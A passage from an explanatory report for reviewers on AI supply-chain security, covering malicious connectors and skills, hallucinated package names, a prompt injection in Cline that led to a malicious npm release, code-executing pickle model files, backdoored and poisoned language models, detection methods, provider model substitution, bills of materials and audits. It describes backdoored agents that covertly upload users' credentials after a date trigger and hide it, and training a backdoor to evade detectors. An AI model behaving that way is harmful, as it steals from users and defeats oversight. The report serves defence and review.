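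Approving a connector once isn't enough, because the connector can change later. If it runs on its maker's servers, the maker can alter a description or the underlying code without the vendor installing anything. If it runs on the vendor's machines, an update can introduce the change.

Koi Security reported a case of the second kind in September 2025. Someone unaffiliated with Postmark had published postmark-mcp, a connector that let AI assistants send mail through the Postmark email service. The first 15 versions were harmless, so a review of any of them would have correctly found nothing wrong. Version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an outside address.

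The vendor can save a fingerprint of each tool description and block the tool when the fingerprint changes. This would catch a new hostile instruction in the description, but not the change to postmark-mcp, which was in the code. The vendor can also lock the version of connectors that run on its own machines. It can't inspect the running code of a connector that someone else hosts, so it has to rely on narrow permissions and the host's promises.

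### Malicious skills

A skill is an installable package of instructions, and often code, that extends what an agent can do, such as matching invoices with purchase orders. Skills are harder to screen than ordinary libraries because the harmful part can be a plain sentence. An instruction to send a copy of each invoice to an outside address for "backup" might be legitimate in one company and theft in another.

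For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 31,132 skills from two public marketplaces, using code analysis and a language model. About 26.1% had at least one vulnerability, such as a route for sending data out or a request for excessive permissions. Skills that included scripts were about twice as likely to have one as skills with instructions alone. Patterns in 5.2% of all the skills strongly suggested malicious intent.

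That last figure counts suspicious patterns, not confirmed attacks. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) tested how skills behaved and confirmed that 157 of 98,380 were malicious, or about 0.16%. The samples differ, but most of the gap probably comes from this difference in what was counted. The lower figure may miss malicious skills that did nothing harmful during the test. Even so, a company that installs a random skill is much more likely to get a carelessly written one than a malicious one, and carelessly written skills can also expose data.

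For the invoice assistant, a reviewer should ask who can install skills and whether someone reads both their instructions and their code, because a scan for known malware covers only part of the risk.

### Package names that models invent

Language models that write code sometimes refer to libraries that don't exist. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, note the invented names and publish malware under those names on a public registry. A developer who later follows the same suggestion will install the attacker's package. If a coding agent installs packages by itself, the developer may never see the name.

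In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked whether each recommended package existed. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

The attack depends on models inventing the same name repeatedly, so the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker could therefore find names that models invent consistently by repeating prompts.

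The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to current models. Coding agents can also now check whether a package exists before they recommend it, but this check fails once an attacker has registered the name. A cooldown of a few days doesn't help much either, since the attacker can register the name months in advance. A private list of approved packages helps because the installer rejects any name that nobody has reviewed.

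### When an injection leads to a malicious release

An attacker can also use prompt injection to compromise a supplier. This is what happened to Cline, the coding assistant whose public repository received a hostile bug report in January 2026. The security researcher Adnan Khan had found the weakness and described how an attacker could get from a bug report to a release:

1. Cline used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports, and the agent's prompt included each report's title.
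2. A hostile title could make the agent install a package from the attacker, which then ran the attacker's code.
3. The sorting job had no permission to publish Cline. But it shared a store of temporary files with the job that did, and the attacker's code could replace files there.
4. The publishing job loaded the altered files, which gave the attacker its publishing tokens.

Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January and published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the vulnerable workflow and replaced its credentials, but it revoked the wrong publishing token. On 17 February someone used the token that still worked to publish Cline 2.3.0 on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Installing that version also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without asking the user. Cline 2.3.0 was downloaded about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

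OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the harm was limited, but the attacker could have delivered a credential stealer in the same way. The people who installed Cline had no chance to block the hostile text, because only the compromised update reached their systems.

Narrower permissions for the sorting agent would have helped, because it only needed to read reports and add labels, not run commands or share files with a publishing job. As with Trivy and LiteLLM, the attacker also benefited from a credential that should have stopped working.

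Testing the invoice assistant would not reveal a weakness like Cline's, because the weakness would be in how the vendor develops the product. A reviewer should ask whether the vendor uses AI agents to read bug reports, outside code or support emails, and which credentials those agents could reach if a stranger took control of them through that text.

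## How can a model be compromised, and can a reviewer detect it?

A vendor that has locked its libraries and checked its connectors still depends on models that other people trained. The invoice assistant uses an embedding model that the vendor downloaded and a language model that runs on a provider's servers. The downloaded file could contain code that attacks the vendor's machines. Either model could have learned hidden behaviour during training. The provider could change or replace the hosted model without telling the vendor. A reviewer can check fairly well for malicious code in a file, only partly for hidden behaviour, and hardly at all for an unannounced replacement.

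### Model files that run code

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a file of numbers should be harmless. But many models come in pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. When software loads a pickle file, Python carries out those instructions:

1. It imports a function that the file names. In an honest file, this is typically a function that builds a table of numbers.
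2. It reads the function's inputs from the file.
3. It calls the function with those inputs.

An attacker can instead name a function that runs system commands. The command runs with the vendor's access as soon as the vendor loads the embedding model, before the model processes any invoices.

The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. It doesn't protect against scripts that come with the model or show that the numbers are the original ones. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that the security startup HiddenLayer found a way to impersonate the service that converted models to safetensors on Hugging Face, the largest public model collection. An attacker could have used this to replace other people's models.

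Some model formats other than pickle can also carry code. *4M Models Scanned*, from the security company Protect AI, lists checks the company added for several of these formats, including one in which malicious code runs while the model is in use. A vendor's statement that it avoids pickle therefore doesn't rule out malicious code in its models.

PyTorch, a popular library for running models, now restricts pickle files to a list of approved functions by default. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that, in an earlier test, this restricted loader flagged 219 of 1,496 Hugging Face models for using something outside the list. Some honest publishers therefore require users to turn the restriction off. A reviewer can search the vendor's code for `weights_only=False`, the setting that does this.

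### What scanners have found and missed

Hugging Face runs its own scanners and those of outside companies on public models. It usually flags a suspicious model without removing it, so a warning protects only vendors who read it. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions there and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Most of those models may be harmless, because Protect AI flags any file that can run arbitrary code, whatever its purpose. Searches for malicious models have found far fewer. Pradhan and colleagues cite one that found 91 among about 760,000 models and another that found 14 among 12,793.

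Scanners also miss malicious files. Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* (2024) reported that Protect AI had found 3,354 models with malicious code on Hugging Face, and that Hugging Face's scans had not marked 1,347 of them unsafe. Protect AI published those figures when it launched a competing scanner.

PickleScan, a widely used scanner that Hugging Face relies on, has had several flaws. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes four, since fixed, and JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three more. One of them let an attacker get a standard pickle file past the scanner just by giving it a file extension associated with PyTorch, according to the US vulnerability database (NVD, *CVE-2025-10155 Detail*).

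Pradhan and colleagues tested five open-source tools on 3,000 popular models and on 3,000 malicious files, which they made by adding code to other models.

| Tool | Malicious files flagged | Ordinary files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 2,681 | 0 |

Fickling caught every malicious file, but it also flagged 94% of the ordinary ones, so a vendor would learn almost nothing from its warnings. ModelTracer did best. It loads each file and monitors what the file does, which takes more computing power and requires an isolated environment.

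The hardest attack to detect replaced a standard Python component that the restricted loader trusts. None of Hugging Face's five scanners flagged a sample of it. But the victim must first install the attacker's package, and an attacker who can get a package installed may not need a malicious model. The other two attacks required the victim to install or download extra code and to turn off PyTorch's restriction. The zeros in the table are a good reason not to rely on PickleScan alone, but they don't mean that an attacker can easily compromise a vendor that uses the default settings and installs nothing extra.

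The invoice assistant's vendor can reduce this risk further by loading the downloaded model once on an isolated machine with no credentials, converting it to safetensors there, and deploying only the converted file. A reviewer can verify each step.

### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A file can pass every malware scan and still contain a model that someone has trained to misbehave, because there are no suspicious instructions for the scanner to find. A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in its input. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this kind of backdoor from malicious code because the harmful behaviour is part of what the model has learned.

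An attacker can publish a backdoored model or slip poisoned examples into data that someone else uses for training. An attacker can also publish a malicious adapter, a small add-on that alters a model's behaviour. A vendor could make a trustworthy model unsafe by adding such an adapter, perhaps one advertised as improving how the model reads invoices. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list hidden triggers among the risks of both adapters and outside fine-tuning data.

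If the embedding model is backdoored, a trigger phrase in a supplier's email could make the contract search return a passage that favours the supplier. The model couldn't draft a payment, since it only outputs numbers.

### The 250-document experiment

Language models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be impractical for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested that assumption. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

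The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. They generally trained larger models on more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The goal was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, a behavior that is harmless and easy to measure.

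The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. A 0.1% share would have been 260 million tokens.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they trained an existing model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

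The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would backdoor a commercial assistant. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted this early survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related test, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. They also added the poisoned documents to the training data themselves, whereas a model maker might filter out pages of gibberish. Producing gibberish is also a much simpler behaviour than diverting a payment.

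### Backdoors in models that use tools

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) addressed some of those gaps. It poisoned the early training data of three models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that runs commands. The backdoors survived, but these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to plant a more harmful behaviour. Their agents handled software tasks normally until the system date reached 2026. Then they made the correct tool call and added a second one that uploaded the user's credentials. This happened on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in the main test the agents' replies never mentioned the upload. Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the backdoor.

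A product with a backdoor like this could pass a compliance review in December and start stealing credentials in January. A reviewer could ask the vendor to repeat some tests with the date set forward, but this would catch only backdoors triggered by a date.

The researchers repeated the training 161 times with different amounts of data. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but no model learned the backdoor from fewer than 750, so 250 isn't a universal threshold. Adding more poisoned examples can also make the attack easier to catch. When they outnumbered clean ones, 20 of 27 backdoored models misbehaved on more than 2% of ordinary requests.

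### Methods for detecting backdoors

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe, needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs using different settings. Some of them may reproduce poisoned training examples.
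2. It looks for strings that recur across these outputs.
3. It adds pieces of those strings to ordinary questions and measures whether they affect the model's internal processing and answers in the way that triggers do.
4. It keeps the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's answers enough.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to check a suspect model for a backdoor without running it. The method compares the model's weights with those of the original model and a few clean variants, and looks for a token that fine-tuning has made the suspect model unusually sensitive to.

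Other methods don't need the weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it and checks for signs of a backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor for tool calls. A small, fast model screens each call before it runs and sends the most suspicious ones to a larger model, which uses the conversation to determine whether the user's request justifies the call.

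| Method | Detected | False alarms | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful response; 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models | Models with up to 14 billion parameters |
| Weight comparison (Khilar) | Part of the trigger in 14 of 14 cases | 0 of 6 clean models | Models with under 400 million parameters |
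| Feeding output back (*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*) | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds | 0.17% of rounds on clean models | Six models |
| Tool-call monitor (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Every malicious call | 1.73% of legitimate calls | One malicious command in many conversations |

These rates measure different things. If rounds were independent, feeding output back 100 times would find a trigger about 89% of the time, but it would also raise a false alarm on a clean model about 16% of the time. Some samples are also very small. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is still about 21%.

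Poisoned adapters are harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites classifiers that perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones, but one needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for each base model. In another study, the detection score fell from a perfect 1.00 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for one with 7 billion, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Detection also becomes less reliable when the trigger isn't a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples from the model was related to the subject. This tested only the memorisation that Microsoft's scanner relies on, not the whole scanner, but it suggests that the scanner would have little relevant output to analyse.

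An attacker who knows the detection method can also train against it. When Khilar penalised a model during training for showing the pattern the method looks for, the backdoor worked as well as before and the method failed on both backdoors tested. As with prompt injection, good results against attackers who don't adapt are weak evidence that a defence will work against those who do. For some types of neural network, cryptographers have proved that someone who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Khilar points out that these proofs don't apply to attackers who can only poison the training data.

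Some scanners don't give a clear answer even on clean models. In a trial on three backdoored and five clean models, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) rated clean models "suspicious" because it had found anomalies but no harmful action. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Microsoft's scanner as a valuable layer of assurance but says it can't certify a large model as clean. If a vendor presents a clean scan, the reviewer should ask which kinds of trigger the scanner can find and whether anyone has tested it on models of that size.

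### Hosted models that change

The invoice assistant's vendor can't scan its main language model because the provider doesn't share the model's files. Microsoft says its scanner doesn't work on models available only through a provider's interface. The vendor also can't see which model answered a request.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls it "model substitution" when a provider covertly runs a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. The provider may only want to save money, for instance by running a compressed version. But compression can change how safely a model behaves, so the vendor's earlier injection tests may no longer apply.

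Version pinning means requesting a specific version of a model instead of the provider's latest. A reviewer can check the vendor's settings and request logs to see which version the vendor requested, but only the provider knows which one ran. The provider may also change the filters or default instructions used with a pinned model.

The vendor learns from change notices about changes the provider chooses to announce. A reviewer can compare a year of notices with the vendor's test records to see whether each relevant change led to a new test.

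Repeated behavioural tests can reveal unannounced changes. The vendor could run the same 300 test invoices every week and compare the drafts. A sharp rise in errors would be good evidence that something had changed, though the vendor would still have to find out what. Small changes are harder to recognise, since a rise from 6 wrong drafts to 12 could easily be chance. Partial substitution is even harder to detect. If the provider sends 5% of requests to a cheaper model, a check of 20 requests has a 36% chance of including none of them. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test invoices and use the advertised model for those.

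*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for partial substitution that needs only the model's text. Honest providers may run the same model with different settings, such as how much randomness they allow, which can make it look like a different model. These settings tend to shift all the answers, whereas partial substitution leaves individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write, and the test looks for those. *API-TAIL* reports that it detects low rates of substitution with few requests while keeping false alarms under control. A positive result would justify asking the provider for an explanation, but a negative one wouldn't prove that every request went to the right model.

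### Where checking stops and trust begins

| Problem | What a reviewer can check | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a model file | The format, the loader's settings, scan results and what the file does on an isolated machine | That the file doesn't use a technique these checks miss |
| Hidden behaviour in a downloaded model or adapter | Where the file came from, any suitable backdoor scan and tests of the product | That the publisher and its data sources were honest |
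| Hidden behaviour in a hosted model | The tool calls it makes and tests of the product | The provider's training data and its own checks for backdoors |
| A changed or substituted hosted model | The pinned version, change notices and dated test results | That the provider ran the advertised model for each request |

A signature can show that a downloaded model is the file its publisher released, but not that the publisher trained it honestly.

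Microsoft's scanner can't examine either of the invoice assistant's models. The vendor doesn't have the hosted model's files, and the embedding model generates no text for the scanner to search. The vendor therefore has to limit what a backdoored model could do. The payment limits that reduce the damage from a successful prompt injection also help against a backdoor, because they apply no matter why the model misbehaves. A reviewer can test these limits without knowing anything about the model's training.

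## What do bills of materials, signatures and provenance records prove?

The invoice assistant's vendor can collect records about each library or model it downloads. A bill of materials lists what a product contains, a signature identifies who released a file, and a provenance record describes how the file was built. None of them proves that the component is safe, and some would look normal even for a malicious release.

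### Software bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a product, and the components inside those. A vendor makes one by running a tool on its source code, during the build, or on the finished program. The tool produces a machine-readable file, usually in CycloneDX or SPDX format.

The latest government guidance on what an SBOM should contain is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published with 17 partner agencies on 29 July. It replaces a US list from 2021 and creates no legal requirement. Eight of its 17 data fields describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependencies, fingerprint (or hash) and hashing method. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, such as who made it, when and with which tool.

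The 2021 list covered only top-level dependencies, while the new one also covers transitive dependencies. The assistant's SBOM should therefore include LiteLLM even if it was installed as a dependency of an agent framework. The SBOM's author must also distinguish unknown information from information it is withholding.

Another new field records the stage of the software's life cycle at which the author made the SBOM. An SBOM made from source code may contain only the vendor's version requirement, such as "LiteLLM 1.80 or later", whereas one made after the build can record the version the installer picked.

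An SBOM doesn't prove that its list is complete or that anything on it is safe. CISA's guidance doesn't cover checks of accuracy and completeness, but it suggests analysing the finished program for components that the SBOM omits. A cloud vendor may change its service several times a day, so it should keep old SBOMs. A customer investigating an incident needs the SBOM for the day it happened.

### AI bills of materials

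An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and datasets, with their licences and origins, to an SBOM. CISA was already recommending in 2023 that SBOMs cover models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). Governments had no agreed list of AI fields until the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published one on 12 May 2026. Of its 50 elements, 13 describe each model and 10 describe each dataset. The rest cover the whole system, its infrastructure, its security, its performance and the AIBOM itself. The list is voluntary. ANSSI, the French agency that helped to write it, says in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that it expects the list to change as AI develops.

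The entry below describes the assistant's embedding model in CycloneDX, with invented values.

| Field | Sample value | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | `machine-learning-model` | What the model does in the product |
| `publisher` | Example Lab | Whether the lab really controlled the account that uploaded the model |
| `name` | contract-embed-small | Whether another publisher uses the same name |
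| `version` | 7d3e91c | Whether a later version fixed a flaw |
| `purl` (a standard identifier) | `pkg:huggingface/example-lab/contract-embed-small@7d3e91c` | Whether the vendor's copy matches the published one |
| `hashes` | SHA-256: 9b41… | Whether the weights contain a backdoor |
| `licenses` | Apache-2.0 | Whether the publisher had the right to grant this licence |
| `pedigree.ancestors` | example-base-v2 | How fine-tuning changed the earlier model |
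| `modelCard.modelParameters.datasets` | Public Contracts Corpus, version 3 | Whether the publisher also used other data |

The fingerprint is the easiest field to verify. A reviewer can recalculate it from the file on the vendor's server and compare it with the one in the AIBOM. But if the vendor converted the model to safetensors after downloading it, the new file will have a different fingerprint. The AIBOM should then list both files and record that the new one was converted from the original.

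The dataset field is much harder to verify. Even if the AIBOM includes the dataset's fingerprint, a match only identifies the dataset and doesn't prove that the publisher trained these weights on it.

The G7 list also has no separate element for a system's level of autonomy, which would help people judge how much damage a compromised agent could do. The working group considered adding one but decided against it. An AIBOM could therefore meet the minimum without making clear whether the assistant drafts payments or sends them. The list does have a field for security controls, where a vendor can name its defences against prompt injection, but a reviewer still needs test results for any control listed there.

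### What makers of closed models disclose

The vendor can fill in much less for the hosted language model. Makers of closed models generally publish a name, version identifiers, technical limits such as context length, terms of use and a system card with test results. They don't release the weights, and they describe their training data only in broad terms. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) records that officials from US agencies complained in July 2025 that these datasets aren't public.

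Without the weights, the vendor can't calculate a fingerprint. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tells SBOM authors in this position to mark the value as unknown. The vendor should mark the training datasets as unknown too. The model's maker knows what they were, but under CISA's rule "withheld" refers to information that the SBOM's author is holding back.

A reviewer should therefore expect gaps in the hosted model's entry and shouldn't treat them as carelessness. A complete entry would be more suspicious, because the vendor would have had to get the missing facts from the model's maker or invent them.

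### Signatures

To sign a package or model file, the publisher's software calculates the file's fingerprint and combines it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. The check fails if even one byte has changed. Services such as Sigstore link each signature to the signer's login and record it in a public log, so publishers don't have to guard a key for years.

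A valid signature doesn't show that the rightful owner was using the key or login, that the file was harmless when it was signed, or that the file is current. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) describes an attack that replaces a corrected skill with an older, vulnerable version. The old signature is still valid, so the vendor also has to check the version number.

An SBOM can also carry a signature, which proves that nobody has altered the list since its author signed it, but not that the list is complete.

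### Provenance records and SLSA

A provenance record connects a finished file to its source. The build service writes down the file's fingerprint, the source repository and exact revision, the build instructions and its own identity, then signs the record. The customer's installer can compare these details with a rule, for example that LiteLLM packages must come from LiteLLM's repository and its usual build process. Without such a rule, the record won't stop any package from being installed.

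The best-known framework for these records is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). Since version 1.0 it has had three levels for builds, above a level 0 for no guarantees:

- At level 1, a provenance record exists.
- At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it.
- At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps, which makes the record much harder to forge.

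Rahman, Acar and colleagues (2026) report in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* that many participants at an industry meeting were unsure how to interpret or apply the SLSA levels. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, describes four levels, which matches an early version of the framework. If a vendor claims "SLSA level 3", a reviewer should ask which version it means and which of the product's components reached that level.

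A provenance record can be accurate even when the software is malicious, because a secure build service will build hostile source code as written. One official in Hamer and colleagues' report made a similar point about promises to follow secure development practices, saying that a clean kitchen can still produce dangerous food.

Some projects make their builds reproducible, so that anyone who builds the same source gets an identical file. A difference between two builds can then reveal tampering. But Rahman and colleagues found that few teams manage reproducible builds consistently, and their participants agreed that such builds aren't enough protection by themselves.

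Reproducing a model is harder still, because training a large one again would be very expensive and randomness in training may produce different weights anyway. Participants suggested signing a record of each training step instead. The record would document what the model's maker did, but an outsider usually could not afford to repeat the training.

### Which of these would have stopped the LiteLLM attacks?

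In March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to upload malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. In October, they got LiteLLM's own release system to build and sign a malicious version. Some of the measures give different results for the two attacks.

| Measure | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM or AIBOM | Would have let it through, but sped up the search for affected systems | The same |
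| Signature from LiteLLM's release system | Would have blocked it, if the attackers couldn't also sign | Would have let it through |
| Provenance rule | Would have blocked it, if genuine releases had provenance records | Would have blocked it only if the rule checked the source repository |
| Exact version and fingerprint | Would have blocked it, unless the vendor updated during the attack | The same |
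| Three-day waiting period | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |

**Bills of materials.** An SBOM would have listed version 1.82.8 like any other version, so it helps only after someone discovers the attack. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook estimates that a company with SBOMs can then check whether it is affected in seconds instead of hours. That difference matters because stolen credentials keep working until someone replaces them. An AIBOM would have added little, because the attackers didn't alter a model.

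The search would still have missed some machines, because a product's SBOM doesn't normally cover build tools such as Trivy or developers' code editors. LiteLLM reached FutureSearch through a code editor. The vendor therefore also needs an inventory of these tools.

A rule that accepted only packages signed by LiteLLM's release system would have stopped the March upload if the attackers couldn't reach the signing key. But LiteLLM lists a shared build environment among the causes of the attack, and malware that could read publishing credentials there might also have found a signing key. The malicious release in October had a genuine signature, so the same rule would have accepted it.

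*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* describes the March attack as a mismatch between source code and package. A provenance rule detects this kind of mismatch, because the attackers' upload didn't come from LiteLLM's build process.

The October release came from LiteLLM's release system, but the attacker had pointed that system at a look-alike repository. A rule that checked only the build service's identity would have accepted the release, while one that also checked the source repository could have rejected it if the provenance record named the repository that actually supplied the code.

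A lock file would have protected the vendor only as long as it pinned a clean version. If a developer had refreshed it during the attack, it would have recorded the malicious file's fingerprint as the correct one, because PyPI was offering that file as an official release. Checking fingerprints would then not have detected the malware.

A version number without a fingerprint gives weaker protection because version labels can be redirected, as happened with Trivy's add-on. Some companies at the September 2025 industry meeting were already pinning such add-ons to an exact revision. On PyPI, an attacker with a stolen token could once add a new file to an old, trusted release. By July 2026, PyPI was rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to PyPI staff member Seth Larson, quoted by Willison. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method.

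Waiting a day before installing new releases would have been enough to avoid both attacks, because PyPI quarantined the malicious versions within hours. Some installers can enforce a wait, including pnpm, which installs JavaScript packages. But a wait of a few days wouldn't have stopped the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, because it was discovered about five weeks after the first malicious release. The attacker had spent years becoming a trusted maintainer, and their signature on the release was valid.

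### Why these records don't reveal hostile instructions or backdoors

A file's fingerprint depends on its bytes, regardless of their meaning. If someone changes a skill's instructions so that it sends invoices to an outside address, the fingerprint changes, but correcting a spelling mistake would change it too. If the hostile instruction was already there when the publisher signed the skill, every later signature check will succeed.

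Badhe and colleagues conclude that SBOMs, SLSA and signing can verify a skill package's integrity but can't determine how a model will interpret its text. Bhardwaj describes a lock file for connectors that similarly detects tampering but doesn't analyse behaviour.

Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, produces a bill of materials for skills and analyses what they can do. Bhardwaj tested it on 540 skills, half of them malicious. It raised no false alarms, and its reported score implies that it caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones. Its formal guarantee covers only access that a skill doesn't declare. The guarantee wouldn't cover a skill that declares network access and then sends invoices to a thief, so a person still has to read the instructions and judge whether they make sense for the company.

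The same applies to a backdoored model. Its weights can match their fingerprint, carry the publisher's signature and come with an accurate list of datasets, even though one of those datasets contains 250 poisoned documents that nobody has noticed. If someone later discovers the poisoning, the list helps vendors find the affected models. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, give this as one reason to record data origins.

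### A test of AIBOMs in operation

Radanliev and colleagues also built a system that automatically creates AIBOMs for trusted research environments, which are secured systems where researchers analyse sensitive data such as health records. The system adds fields to CycloneDX for the model's fingerprint, training data, running conditions and output. Its software agents inspect each job before, during and after it runs, record its components and look them up in databases of known vulnerabilities.

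The team tested the system mainly in simulated and replayed conditions, with these results:

- Across 17 data science workflows with 6,520 components, it matched 181 known vulnerabilities. Of the matches it made, 96.2% were correct, and it found 91.4% of the vulnerabilities it should have found.
- When the researchers used the records to rebuild software environments in four separate systems, the rebuilt versions matched the originals with 98.7% fidelity. In a further test, the containers were identical at three of four sites.
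- The time an analyst needed for each check fell from 110 minutes to 41, or by 63%.

The time saving is encouraging for vendors that would otherwise compile these records manually. However, about one in 12 vulnerabilities was missed, mostly because of undocumented components and unclear version numbers, so an automated AIBOM can still be incomplete.

The evaluation covered formats, speed, reproducibility and known vulnerabilities, so it doesn't show how well an AIBOM would protect against a new attack. On the morning of 24 March, no database listed the malicious LiteLLM versions, so the system would have found no match. Radanliev and colleagues leave studies of AIBOMs in independent organisations to future work.

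Their sample file also has a small compatibility problem. It labels the model `ai-model`, while *Minimum Elements*, a developer's proposal for checking AIBOMs, uses the CycloneDX label `machine-learning-model`. The validation code printed in the paper accepts any text in that field, but another company's tool might not recognise the entry as a model.

### What practitioners doubt

The Secure Software Supply Chain Center (S3C2), a US research group, held the two 2025 meetings that Hamer and Rahman and their colleagues describe. Twelve people from six US government agencies attended the July meeting, and ten people from eight companies attended the September one. With so few invited participants, the reports can't show how common a problem is, but they describe specific problems.

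According to Hamer and colleagues, some vendors refused to give agencies an SBOM, while others supplied part of one or said only that they used open-source software. Different tools also produced different SBOMs for the same program. One participant trusted vendors' SBOMs so little that they asked for the source code to generate their own SBOMs. Others found SBOMs useful, and one said they removed the need to reanalyse a whole product after each new version.

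Companies at the industry meeting said they had trouble verifying large numbers of provenance records. They had to store a lot of data, replace signing keys and check files that stayed in use for years. They also often couldn't tell which automated process had run a build, which makes the build's provenance record hard to trust.

CISA is more optimistic, and states in its 2026 guidance that tools have improved enough for recipients to expect accurate SBOM data. A year earlier, the government participants had described the tools as only on the verge of being able to produce good SBOMs with some effort. CISA has promoted SBOMs for years and cites no measurements to support its 2026 claim, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that a vendor's SBOM is accurate.

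The officials also didn't know which fields an AIBOM should contain at a minimum. The G7 has since listed 50 minimum elements, which may be more than a small vendor can keep up to date. Some of the officials had warned against putting everything into one document.

A reviewer can test the invoice assistant's records in an afternoon. They can run a second SBOM tool on the product and ask the vendor to explain any differences. They can also name a library and a past date, then measure how long the vendor takes to find every system that had that library installed then. Finally, they can check that the vendor enforces its fingerprints by asking the vendor to alter one package on a test machine and confirming that the installer rejects it.

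## What do SOC 2 and ISO audits examine, and how far can a buyer rely on them?

When a customer asks the invoice assistant's vendor for proof of security, the vendor will probably send a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Both come from auditors who examined how the vendor runs its business. Neither type of audit requires anyone to attack the assistant, so a clean result may not show whether the assistant can resist prompt injection.

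### How a SOC 2 examination works

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for System and Organization Controls (SOC) examinations, and only an accounting firm can issue the report. A SOC 2 report can cover up to five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The AICPA's Trust Services Criteria list what a company has to achieve in each. Almost every report covers security, which has 33 criteria, numbered CC1.1 to CC9.2.

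Each criterion describes an outcome, and the company chooses its own controls to reach it. The AICPA also publishes "points of focus" that suggest what to consider, but they aren't a checklist. For the invoice assistant, an examination would go roughly like this:

1. The vendor chooses the subjects and draws the boundary of the system. It could choose security alone and leave out processing integrity, which deals with whether a system processes data completely and accurately. That would be a significant omission for a product that drafts payments.
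2. The vendor's managers write a description of the system, including its software, staff, data and controls, and sign a statement that the description is accurate.
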